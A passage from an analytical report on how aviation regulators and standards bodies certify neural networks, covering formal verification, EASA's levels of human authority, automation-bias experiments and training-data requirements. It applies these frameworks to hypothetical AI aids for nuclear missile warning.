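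The FAA settles unusual certification questions through issue papers, which record what the applicant must show. Collins began with a white paper that covered three subjects:

- the network's design, its purpose and its operational design domain, which is the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work
- the training data, how Collins had collected and prepared them, and the training procedure
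- test results for the network's accuracy and reliability

The two sides then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA approved as issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The method applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its requirements, even though the network was only one component of a larger program.

The issue paper establishes what evidence would be enough to approve a product, but it does not approve one. Neither Ford nor Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the function has entered service. Both accounts come at least partly from Collins, since Cofer works there too.

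The case was easy in some respects. DO-178C requires no structural coverage or code review at level D, so Collins could avoid some of the hardest questions about neural networks. Collins also had a conventional algorithm that could presumably give the right answer for any flight, so its engineers could check the network on as many examples as they liked. The developer of the warning classifier would have no such reference, because no algorithm can give the right answer for every infrared track.

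### The delays in Europe

EASA has repeatedly expected to grant its first approval sooner than it could. In October 2024, its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that the agency's framework would allow a first certification in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). He later said that EASA might, in early 2026, certify a system for detecting other aircraft (CAPA, *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*).

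There is no public evidence that EASA granted a first approval. EASA (2026) summarised its work on AI for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September and named no approved product. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a report on EASA's own AI conference that month, doesn't mention one either. EASA could have approved a product without mentioning it either time, but it would probably have announced a first approval.

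The developer Daedalean was similarly optimistic. It applied for approval of a traffic-detection system in December 2021 and planned to have it certified at level C in 2023. It then hoped to reach level B in 2024, with a system that could land an aircraft in an emergency. (Soudain may have been referring to Daedalean's traffic-detection system, but the public accounts do not confirm this.)

General rules are also unfinished. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, and the comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that the agency had not yet responded to the comments and that a second proposal would adapt the rules to each area of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA can set special conditions for individual projects, so the lack of final rules does not by itself prevent an approval.

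### Full coverage from two tests

A toy neural network shows why structural coverage reveals so little about a trained model. The network reads the distance *d* to another aircraft, from 0 to 4 kilometres, and should recommend a turn throughout that range by giving a score above 0.5. It has two neurons, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = max(0, d − 2)

h₂ = max(0, d − 3)

score = 1 − 0.6h₁ + 1.2h₂

At 1 kilometre both neurons give 0, so the score is 1. At 4 kilometres h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the score is again 1. Both results are correct. Together, the two tests run every instruction and take each "max" both ways, which would satisfy even the coverage requirement for level A. But at 3 kilometres h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the score is 0.4 and the network recommends no turn.

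The tests missed the case in which only the first neuron was active. A tester could easily add that case here, but a network with 300 such neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive neurons. Many of those would be impossible, but far too many would remain to test each one.

Measuring coverage does not reveal the mistake in the toy network, because the network has no unreached code. Cofer (2023) made the same criticism and added that coverage cannot show whether a developer had enough training data.

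### What a proof can show

Formal verification replaces individual tests with a mathematical proof about every input in a range. For the toy network, the proof needs only three cases:

| Distance | Active neurons | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 km | Neither | 1 | Always above 0.5 |
| 2–3 km | First | 1 − 0.6(d − 2) | Falls to 0.4 |
| 3–4 km | Both | 0.6d − 1.4 | Rises from 0.4 to 1 |

The second case exposes the error. If the developer changes the 0.6 weight to 0.4, the lowest score becomes 0.6, at 3 kilometres. The same three calculations then prove that the network recommends a turn at every distance in the range, including those nobody tested.

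The best-known aviation example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original design looks up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which is large for avionics hardware, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table. Katz and colleagues then proved safety properties of these networks, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recounts. They used an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions.

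The solver searches for an input that would break a stated rule, and proves the rule if it can establish that no such input exists. In ACAS Xu, a lower score means better advice. One rule required the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Cofer reported that Marabou, a later solver, proved one property of a Boeing collision-avoidance network and found one unintended behaviour.

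The work needed to verify a neural network can grow very quickly with the network's size. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. *Bounding the Black Box* concludes that exact verification is impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. This is probably too firm as a general limit, because the difficulty also depends on the rule being checked and the range of inputs. Proving that a rule holds for tiny changes to one input can be much easier than proving it for every input.

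The warning classifier might be small enough for an exact proof, but stating what to prove is harder. A developer can write a rule for ACAS Xu in terms of distance, angle and speed, but nobody can write an equation that separates every real missile track from every false one. If they could, the warning centre would not need a neural network. A proof could still establish something narrower, such as that the classifier never scores a steadily slowing object above 0.5. That would be useful but would not protect against a false track of an accelerating object, such as one from a leaked test scenario.

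Engineers can also compare ACAS Xu's networks with the original table, an advantage the classifier lacks. Where a network's advice is wrong or cannot be proven right, the system could use the table instead. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) draws on the ACAS Xu research and presents safety nets as a way to certify neural networks by design. EASA is considering formal methods and runtime monitors as possible evidence, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, but its guidance does not rely on either alone.

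### The W-shaped process

The main attempt to write a general standard is ED-324/ARP6983, by a joint committee of SAE and the European standards body EUROCAE that began work in 2019. The committee first published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), a statement of concerns about the existing standards, and then started on a new standard to address them.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down from the system's requirements to the code, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts. ED-324 adds a second V for machine learning, which makes a W. For the warning classifier, the work would go roughly as follows:

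1. Engineers assess the hazards and assign a level, as they would for any other system.
2. They write requirements for the machine-learning constituent, which is the trained model together with the processing of its inputs and outputs. One might limit the share of launches that the classifier misses.
3. They collect and check the data, and divide them into sets for training, validation and final testing.
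4. They train the network and test it against its requirements, which completes the first V.
5. They turn the trained network into software or hardware for the real computer, under the existing standards such as DO-178C.
6. They check that the installed network still performs as the trained one did, and then test the whole system.

The sixth step matters because developers usually train a network on a powerful computer and run it on a smaller one, which may store its weights less precisely. If the smaller computer rounds weights to the nearest 0.05, a weight of 0.31 becomes 0.30. Each change is small, but a network has thousands of weights or more, and testing one piece of software at a time cannot show the combined effect of the changes. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore stress that engineers must check this effect on the integrated system.

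Learning assurance is the evidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the data and training. EASA uses the same concept, which Daedalean says it proposed in 2020 and developed in joint reports with the agency. One of EASA's objectives asks for a measurable limit on how badly a model could perform on new cases. Suppose a classifier misjudges 2% of 10,000 independent test cases that it did not see in training. A standard statistical inequality then gives 95% confidence that its true error rate is no more than 0.02 + √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 3.2%. This limit holds only if future cases come from the same mix as the test cases, which is a serious problem for a system meant to detect a nuclear attack.

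### A late and limited standard

The committee's ballot on a draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced the public consultation that followed in August and September. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June.

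ED-324 missed that date. In late October 2026, the web page of the European group, EUROCAE's WG-114, still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The target for the worked examples and other supporting documents was June 2027.

The first edition will cover only functions up to level C, and only networks that developers train on labelled examples and then leave unchanged in service. It leaves out human factors and information security. Officers relying too heavily on the scores and someone tampering with the training data, two of the greatest dangers for the warning classifier, would therefore not be covered. EUROCAE is preparing separate reports on both subjects.

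### Judging the process or the finished network

EASA wants general guidance before it approves the first products, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications, starting with low-risk ones. In its August roadmap, the FAA (2024) proposed to keep the existing safety processes except where they are clearly inadequate. Its first approvals would cover only "learned" AI, which is fixed after training, and exclude "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The agency is firmer about the need for change on its machine learning page, *Technical Discipline*, where it says that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

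The FAA's main objection to ED-324 is that the draft gives too much weight to how developers build a network and too little to the network they end up with. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the finished model and provide evidence for each:

| Characteristic | Question for the warning classifier |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do its scores match the correct answers in the data? |
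| Behaviour | What does it do with tracks inside and outside its intended conditions? |
| Expected error | How often will it misjudge new tracks? |
| Confidence | How strong is the statistical evidence for its scores? |
| Sensitivity | Could a 1% change in brightness move a score from 0.6 to 0.95? |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover every valid kind of input? |

The FAA has a good argument. Two developers could follow the same process with the same data and still produce different networks, because training usually starts from random weights. Records of the process would not show which network was safer. Ford similarly argued that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however they implement it.

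The committee replies that its approach is also based on performance, and that its process limits development errors and unintended behaviour. Process evidence is necessary for judging the FAA's own measurements. If the test set contains copies of the training examples, a network can score well on it without performing well on new cases, and reviewers could find the mistake only from a record of how the developer handled the data. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about emphasis, but if the FAA declined to accept ED-324, companies might have to pay to prepare separate evidence for the United States and Europe.

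### Why the limit is level C

Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying it will initially accept machine learning only in constituents that contain no level A or B items. EASA's reasons are that the industry has little operating experience with the technology and no accepted way to assure it at those levels. The committee behind ED-324, which includes regulators, set the same limit because it could not agree on guidance for level A or B, and it describes the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. A developer cannot use ED-324 if the hazard assessment assigns a level above C.

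This cautious limit delays machine learning in some of the functions where it could save the most lives. EASA itself notes that some AI applications could improve safety in ways that conventional methods cannot. An emergency landing system of the kind Daedalean planned would be most valuable when the pilot could no longer fly, but a wrong command from it could be catastrophic. The delay is reasonable while nobody can show how often such a system would cause an accident, but keeping the limit becomes harder to defend if good evidence accumulates at level C.

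EASA's latest concept paper, from June 2026, extends its guidance to more autonomous systems and to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. EASA's September summary does not mention levels A or B, so it gives no reason to think the agency has lifted the restriction. Research on the higher levels has started, though. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a study by GE researchers, examines a level A system using three general claims called "overarching properties": that the specified behaviour is what people need, that the system behaves as specified, and that nothing else in it has an unacceptable effect. The FAA has not approved the system.

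### The one combination left for catastrophic failures

A developer might hope to use a level C network in a more critical function by adding an independent guard. For catastrophic failures, ARP4754 lets one member of an independent pair drop to level C if the other is at level A, or lets both be at level B. Machine learning is limited to level C, so only the first option is available, and the guard must be conventional software or hardware at level A. For hazardous failures, a level C network could work with a conventional guard at either level B or C.

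It is uncertain whether regulators would accept even the A and C combination. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA allows no reduction "simply because an ML component is a subset of a larger system", and the FAA applied the same principle to Recommended Cruise Level. Until they have more experience, both want the network to meet the standard they would expect of a conventional component. A developer could argue that an independent guard is a much better reason for a reduction than belonging to a larger system, and that conventional components can also be given a lower level this way. But neither regulator is known to have accepted that argument for a neural network. Recommended Cruise Level is not a precedent, because the whole function was at level D and the network needed no reduction.

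The developer could build the warning classifier to level C and the program of fixed rules about rocket physics to level A, though requiring both to agree would guard only against false alarms. The display would also have to hide the classifier's score until the rules program agreed. If the score appeared earlier, a false reading of 0.97 could persuade the officers by itself, and under ARP4754 the classifier would have to be built to the level required for that effect, which could be A. Hiding the score would leave the officers without it in the first moments after a launch, when they have the least other evidence.

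## EASA's levels of human authority applied to nuclear decision aids

Hiding the classifier's score until another program agrees is a decision about how far the officers should depend on a neural network. EASA has a scale for this dependence, which assurance levels do not describe, and it ranks AI systems by how much authority the human keeps. Nuclear policy could use such a scale, because "a human in the loop" can describe both an officer who studies a score for several minutes and one who has five seconds to stop a machine.

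### Six levels of authority

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, defines three levels and divides each in two. The aviation examples below are illustrations, some adapted from the paper's use cases, and EASA has not ruled on them.

| Level | Name or description | What the human keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Every decision and action | Software predicts an aircraft's climb rate for a controller |
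| 1B | Assistance in choosing decisions and actions | Every decision and action, after seeing a suggestion | Recommended Cruise Level suggests an altitude |
| 2A | Cooperation | Direction, oversight and override | The pilot chooses a taxi route and the system steers along it |
| 2B | Collaboration | Oversight and override, while the system makes some decisions | A virtual co-pilot replans a diversion with the pilot and takes over the radio |
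| 3A | The system decides and acts, safeguarded by a human | Remote monitoring | A cargo drone flies its own route under a distant supervisor |
| 3B | The system decides and acts unsupervised | Nothing during the operation | A drone picks an emergency landing site with nobody watching |

Levels 1 and 2 differ in who carries out the action. At level 1 the person does everything, with or without advice from the system. At level 2 the system can select and carry out actions, but the person can override it at any time and remains accountable. Level 2 includes cooperating systems, which keep to a fixed division of tasks, and collaborating systems, which can change that division as the work goes on. At level 3 the system has full authority to make and carry out decisions, and EASA expects to have to reconsider who is accountable.

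EASA's September 2026 summary also lists a level 0, for software that gathers and analyses information with no direct contact with a user and no link to decision-making. A program that merged satellite detections out of the officers' sight would not qualify, because it would still be linked to decision-making.

### From concept paper to regulation

The concept paper is guidance. EASA began turning it into rules on 10 November 2025 by publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2, and only AI that learns from data. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that it leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

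The consultation was supposed to last three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It did not close until March 2026, so EASA presumably extended it. EASA had still not answered the comments in September, AVweb reported. There is no public sign yet of the second proposal EASA promised for 2026.

In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper. It explores level 3, including operations in which the human user is absent. EASA took comments until 12 August, so the definitions could still change. They would not bind a nuclear authority in any case, because the AI Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes.

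### How the level changes the developer's duties

A system's level of authority is separate from its assurance level, which depends on the harm a failure could cause. A neural network that estimated airspeed for the pilots' display would be at level 1A because the pilots would still make every decision, but a wrong value could contribute to the loss of the aircraft. A network that dimmed the cabin lights by itself would be at level 3B, and its assurance level could be E.

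EASA uses a system's authority and criticality to decide how much evidence to require. Every applicant must analyse safety, security and ethics in full, but the depth of the remaining guidance, on AI assurance, human factors and leftover risk, can vary with both. EASA also lowers its initial limit from assurance level C to level D for unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels. The lower limit would apply to a tool that learned to group radar and satellite patterns without labels.

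Explanations have two audiences. Engineers and accident investigators need detail about how the model works, and users need information they can act on, early enough to act on it. In practice the second kind changes with the level:

- At 1A, an officer needs to know what a score means and when to distrust it.
- At 1B, the officer also needs the reasons why one option ranks above another.
- At level 2, the officer needs to know what the system is about to do while there is still time to stop it.
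- At 3B, nobody is present to read an explanation, so only the engineers' and investigators' needs remain.

Level 2 also requires more human-factors work, because the developer has to design the override and the exchange of tasks between person and machine. The agency treats monitoring as a continuing duty after approval. The system must record data so that its operators can watch for declining safety and investigators can reconstruct an accident. As the user's role shrinks, those records have to reveal more of the errors that the user would once have noticed.

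Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* show that EASA moved over-reliance from the ethics assessment to the human-factors guidance. That seems the better place, because human-factors specialists can measure over-reliance in a simulator. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias.

### Classifying four nuclear aids

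Besides the warning classifier, three hypothetical tools cover most of what officers have proposed in public. One combines satellite, radar and other reports into a single probability that an attack is under way. Another ranks response options for the president. The last monitors the communication links and, when a link appears unsafe, moves an order to another path after five seconds unless an operator objects.

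| Aid | Likely level | Grounds for dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Warning classifier | 1A | Higher if it hides tracks with low scores |
| Sensor fusion tool | 1A | 1B or higher if procedures attach a response to the number |
| Option-ranking tool | 1B | Higher if it shows only the top few options |
| Automatic rerouting | 2B | 3A or 3B if the operator has no real time to object |

EASA's definitions are unclear about how to classify filtering. If the ranking tool compares 40 options and shows three, the president chooses freely among the three, which looks like level 1B. But the tool has also rejected 37 options, and nobody can override those rejections without seeing them. A developer could reasonably call the filtering analysis of information, while a critic could call it an automatic decision. The same dispute arises if the display hides every track the classifier scores below 0.1.

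Another weakness of EASA's levels is that they depend on who decides and are less informative about what that person can see. The fusion tool gives no advice, so it falls at a lower level than the ranking tool, but it could leave the officers with less evidence to judge. In 1979, crews rejected a false attack warning by comparing the display with individual sensors. An officer who sees only "attack: 94%" cannot tell whether three sensors agree or one has outweighed the others.

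EASA's levels also describe the end user's authority, and in a warning centre the end user is an officer. The president would never see the classifier's score. If an officer accepts a false score of 0.97 and reports high confidence in an attack, the president receives the classifier's error as a human judgement. The classifier stays at Level 1A because people make every decision in that chain.

For the rerouting tool, the dispute is about the phrase "at any time". If an operator needs 12 seconds to read an alert and compare two paths, the five-second window always closes first, so the tool acts unsupervised in practice even though the operator is formally able to override it. That might be acceptable, because ordinary communication networks reroute messages without human approval and the content of the order does not change. A bad path poses a serious risk because it could delay the order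 or expose it to an enemy, but the tool does not influence whether the president gives the order. The warning classifier does have such influence, at the lowest level on the scale that applies to it.

### The American military standard

The US Defense Department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), combines authority and severity in one table. Engineers assign the software to a control category, identify the worst harm it could contribute to, and use the two to look up a criticality index from 1 (the most demanding) to 5.

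| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: acts with no chance for anyone to intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: acts but leaves time to intervene, or displays information that demands immediate action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant: needs something else to complete its command, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
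| 4. Influential: informs decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the developer must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no safety work.

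A false alarm from the warning classifier fits category 4 almost word for word, because the officers do not have to act to avoid harm, which comes only if somebody acts on the alarm. Advisory software whose error could be catastrophic therefore gets index 3, the same as autonomous software whose worst failure is "marginal", such as an injury that makes someone miss a day's work. If the developer leaves the required work unfinished, the remaining risk counts as high under the standard at index 1 but only medium at index 3. Under Defense Department policy, a programme manager can accept a medium risk, while a high one goes to the service's acquisition executive.

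A missed attack could instead be given index 1, because the officers need the warning to start a set procedure at once, which resembles the second half of category 2. The missed attack would then determine how strict the requirements are for the whole program, an odd result for an authority that regards false alarms as the worse error. An engineer might also argue that an enemy attack is not an accident, so the standard does not cover a failure to detect one, which would leave only index 3.

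The table works better for the rerouting tool. If a misrouted order could be catastrophic, the tool gets index 1 whether or not the operator has time to intervene, so arguing that five seconds is enough would not change the index.

EASA likewise bases its requirements on both authority and criticality, but does not combine them in a single index. Human judgement can also lower the requirements earlier, in the hazard assessment that sets the assurance level. Recommended Cruise Level is at assurance level D because pilots decide whether to follow it, and Boeing's rating of MCAS relied on a similar assumption about pilots. Under either system, the soundness of the result depends on the quality of the evidence that people will catch the errors.

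### Authority without time

The main objection to all these categories is that authority may mean little when a decision must be made in minutes. Suppose the fusion tool gives a 94% probability of attack and the officers have six minutes to submit their assessment. Checking with five radar sites, at 90 seconds each, would take seven and a half minutes, so the officers would have to report before they had finished, even if they had full authority. EASA partly concedes the point, stating that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggesting that regulators ask whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal operations.

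On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American crew's Patriot missile system identified a returning British Tornado as a missile homing in on radars. The crew decided to fire, based almost entirely on evidence from the system, and killed the two airmen. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their battery also lacked its own voice and data links to headquarters, so they had few ways to check the identification.

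### Experiments on following wrong advice

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, measured how often people accept wrong advice from a computer. Students performed a simulated flight task in which they watched gauges and responded to events. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid was not perfect but that the gauges were always right.

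The aid gave no warning of a few events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. In a few other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, and the students followed it about 65% of the time.

If the warning officers performed like the students, they would stop only 35% of the classifier's false alarms, so a rate of one in 1,000 would fall to about 0.65 in 1,000. That reduction is far too small to justify a lower assurance level. Officers might do better or worse than this. The students had less training and nothing at stake, but they also had gauges that were always right, and officers have no such source in the first minutes of an attack.

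Professional experience does not seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator and showed them a false engine fire message while the other engine indications were normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, although the pilots said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough evidence of a fire. About two-thirds of them later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there. The study had only 25 pilots, but the false memories are worrying for a warning centre, where an officer might sincerely report that radar supported the score when it had shown nothing clear.

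People can also trust a machine too little, which in a warning centre could mean dismissing a real attack. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft-identification task. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little experience were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make some officers more likely to over-rely on AI than no course would.

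### Training and interface design

Defenders of decision aids reply that over-reliance is a design problem, which good training and displays can reduce, and the evidence partly supports them. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still not completely.

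In a 2000 study of two-person crews, Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias made them follow wrong advice less often, but they missed just as many events when the aid was silent. If the same held for the warning classifier, officers would accept fewer false alarms but miss just as many attacks. Two people also did no better than one, so adding an officer to the watch might not help if both read the same screen.

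Changing the order in which people see information is more promising. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 participants make decisions with help from a simulated AI. Some designs made people think before accepting the advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation beside the advice, but participants rated them least favourably. An authority that chose displays based on officers' preferences could therefore choose a more dangerous design.

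The warning centre could use this method by requiring each officer to record a judgement of the raw track before the score appears. If that took 20 seconds, it would use about a twentieth of the six minutes, and the centre could check afterwards how often the score had changed an officer's mind. The method is harder to apply to the fusion tool, because nobody can combine dozens of sensor reports unaided in 20 seconds. The tool's designers could instead show each sensor's contribution separately, so that officers could see when the 94% depended on a single source.

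The ranking tool's best safeguard may be the time it saves. If AI prepares options as quickly as General Cotton hoped, the president's advisers could in principle use the time saved to question the list. But they would need a rule reserving that time, because a commander who receives options sooner may be expected to choose sooner.

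## What training data must cover, and the absence of nuclear attack data

Good displays and training help officers catch wrong scores, but the number of wrong scores depends largely on the classifier's training data. This data takes over much of the role of written requirements in conventional avionics, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of DO-178 to this shift. A missile-warning authority can collect many examples of rocket launches but has none of a nuclear missile attack.

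### What EASA asks of the data

EASA's guidance starts with the operational design domain. The developer describes the domain with measurable quantities, such as altitude and image brightness, and gives a range for each. The network's domain can be narrower than the aircraft's, so a developer could restrict a landing aid to daylight even if the aircraft also flies at night.

The data must be complete and representative. A complete data set has examples from every part of the domain. A representative data set has independent examples that occur in the same proportions as in service. A set with ten landings in snow and ten in sunshine covers both kinds of weather, but it does not represent an airport in Florida, where snow is rare.

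The labels must also be correct. EASA warns about biased sensors, reliance on a single source of data, and people who label an example wrongly or delete a genuine one because it looks odd. The developer must be able to trace every example to its origin and reproduce every change made to it.

EASA requires three separate sets of data. The developer trains the network on the first, compares versions on the second, and measures the final version on the third. If the developer changes the network after seeing those results, the third set may no longer be valid for testing, because it has influenced the design. This is a serious problem when data are scarce. A warning authority with recordings of only 20 launches of a rare missile might get only one fair test.

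The last item is the limit on errors in new cases, which EASA calls a generalisation bound. One classical formula gives the largest gap between the error rates in development and in service, with probability 1 − δ, as

√((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples and d measures how many different patterns a network of that design could fit. With 100,000 examples, a d of 10,000 and a δ of 0.05, the limit on the gap is 55 percentage points, so a network that made no mistakes in training could still be wrong on more than half of new cases. Lowering the limit to three points would take about 110 million examples.

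EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks. A developer can get a tighter bound from a large test set, as in the earlier example of 10,000 cases, but it holds only for the same mix of cases as in that set.

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a two-year study by Airbus Protect and two partners, tested many of these methods. The generalisation bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. No single tool could establish that a dataset was complete or representative, and experts had to interpret the results.

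### Collecting pictures of runways

One of EASA's worked examples is Daedalean's landing aid for light aircraft, which finds the runway in a camera image and displays guidance to the pilot. It works only by day and in good visibility. Daedalean described the domain by altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. It also added brightness and contrast for the camera.

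EASA suggests assessing completeness by dividing each quantity into ranges and counting the examples in every combination. Four ranges for each of the eight quantities give 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, and collecting 30 images for each combination would require almost two million images. Many combinations cannot occur, because an aircraft's distance and altitude largely determine its glide slope. Experts therefore have to decide which gaps matter.

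The developer checks representativeness by comparing proportions in the images with those in landings. If the sun is low in 20% of landings, about 2,000 of 10,000 images should show a low sun. If only 200 do, a standard statistical test will easily detect the shortage. But no list of quantities covers everything in a photograph. The images could have the right mix of all eight quantities and still show only runways surrounded by farmland. Daedalean therefore also used a program that estimates whether an image resembles the collected data. It should give a high probability for images from the domain and a low one for others.

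Daedalean labelled the four corners of the runway in each image, and several people checked the labels independently. It took runways and landings into account when dividing the images, so that the test set would include runways absent from the training set. Two photographs from the same approach are almost identical, so a random division would have put near-copies of the training images in the test set. A separate group prepared the test set, and nobody labelled it until testing began.

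*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) reports that the guidance system performed well on two test flights in Florida. The flights included 18 approaches, too few to establish how often the system would fail.

### Systems that work as built but perform badly

Car makers use separate standards for two sources of danger. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a coding mistake. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers systems that work as built but perform badly, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in fog. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for the conditions that trigger poor performance. They try to make the system safe under the known conditions and to discover dangerous ones that nobody has thought of.

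Missile warning systems have had both problems. NORAD's faulty chip in 1980 was a malfunction. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. The usual explanation is that the detectors correctly picked up sunlight reflected off high clouds, and the software misinterpreted it. Most of a neural network's errors are also misinterpretations of real input.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies this thinking to data by setting out a life cycle for data sets. Developers first analyse how gaps or errors in the data could cause harm, then write requirements for the data and design and build the set. They verify that the set meets the requirements, validate that it suits its purpose, and maintain it afterwards. If the car meets unexpected conditions on the road, they may have to change the requirements and collect more data.

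### British road signs from German photographs

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies this life cycle to a road-sign detector for self-driving cars in Britain. Hawkins, of the University of York, wrote the example for the standards body BSI.

He starts with the harm that detection errors could cause. A car that misses a stop sign could crash, so the detector must find stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It must also avoid false detections, because a car that brakes for no reason could be hit from behind. He derives five data requirements from these and other safety requirements. The images came from German roads.

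| Data requirement | How the example meets it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Images resemble those from the car's camera | A different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | British signs are usually on the other side of the road |
| All signs are in use in Britain | Removes signs that do not apply there | Signs found only in Britain would still be missing |
| Each label covers the whole sign | Trains the labellers and checks random samples | Some errors will escape the samples |
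| Every sign appears equally often | Merges rare wildlife warnings and discards surplus speed limits | The detector cannot distinguish the merged signs |
| Every viable combination of conditions appears | Adds synthetic images | Synthetic rain may not look like real rain |

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. The German collection has 43 classes of sign, so one image of each class in every combination would take 74,304 images. The collection has about 52,000. Some combinations are impossible or very unlikely, such as thick fog with strong glare, but a detector would need many images of each of the others.

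People outside the development team created the final verification set. It included more images of extreme conditions, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light, and used altered photographs where real ones were unavailable. The chosen network met its accuracy target until the artificial haze reached a level of 0.5. To use that result, an engineer would have to find out how far a driver could see in real fog of the same density.

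### The recordings a warning authority could have

Governments keep most infrared recordings of missiles secret, so outsiders can only infer what the data contain from publicly known launches.

| Source | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Space launches | Many real tracks, mostly from known sites at announced times | Variety, because a few rocket types make up a large share |
| Missile tests | The right engines and flight paths | Numbers, especially for an opponent's newest missiles |
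| Regional missile attacks | Real launches in wartime, sometimes many at once | Long flights, because most of the missiles have short or medium range |
| Past false alarms | Difficult examples of harmless events | Numbers, and recordings from current sensors |
| Simulations | Any number of examples of any event | Proof that the events would look like that |

Space launches are the largest public source of real examples, with more than 250 attempts to reach orbit in 2024. SpaceX's Falcon rockets accounted for about half of those attempts, so training data drawn from that year's launches would contain far more examples of Falcons than of any other rocket family.

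Regional attacks include Iraq's Scud launches in 1991 and Iran's attacks on Israel in 2024. The engines of such missiles usually burn for a minute or two, while those of an intercontinental missile burn for three to five minutes. Large launches of long-range missiles are much rarer. In an August 1991 test, a Soviet submarine fired 16 missiles in about four minutes, but a major nuclear attack could involve hundreds.

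No sensor has recorded a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. The only nuclear attacks, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, came from bombers.

### Detecting a launch and inferring an attack

The lack of attack data matters less for the warning classifier than for the sensor fusion tool. The classifier scores only whether something was launched, and a missile's exhaust looks the same whether it carries a nuclear warhead or a dummy, so test launches are good examples. The fusion tool has the much harder task of estimating the probability that an attack is under way.

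| EASA's requirement | Detecting a launch | Inferring an attack |
|---|---|---|
| A defined domain | Engine type, burn time, viewing angle, cloud and sunlight | Would also need an opponent's plans and the political situation |
| Completeness | Achievable for familiar missiles launched singly | No real nuclear attack to include |
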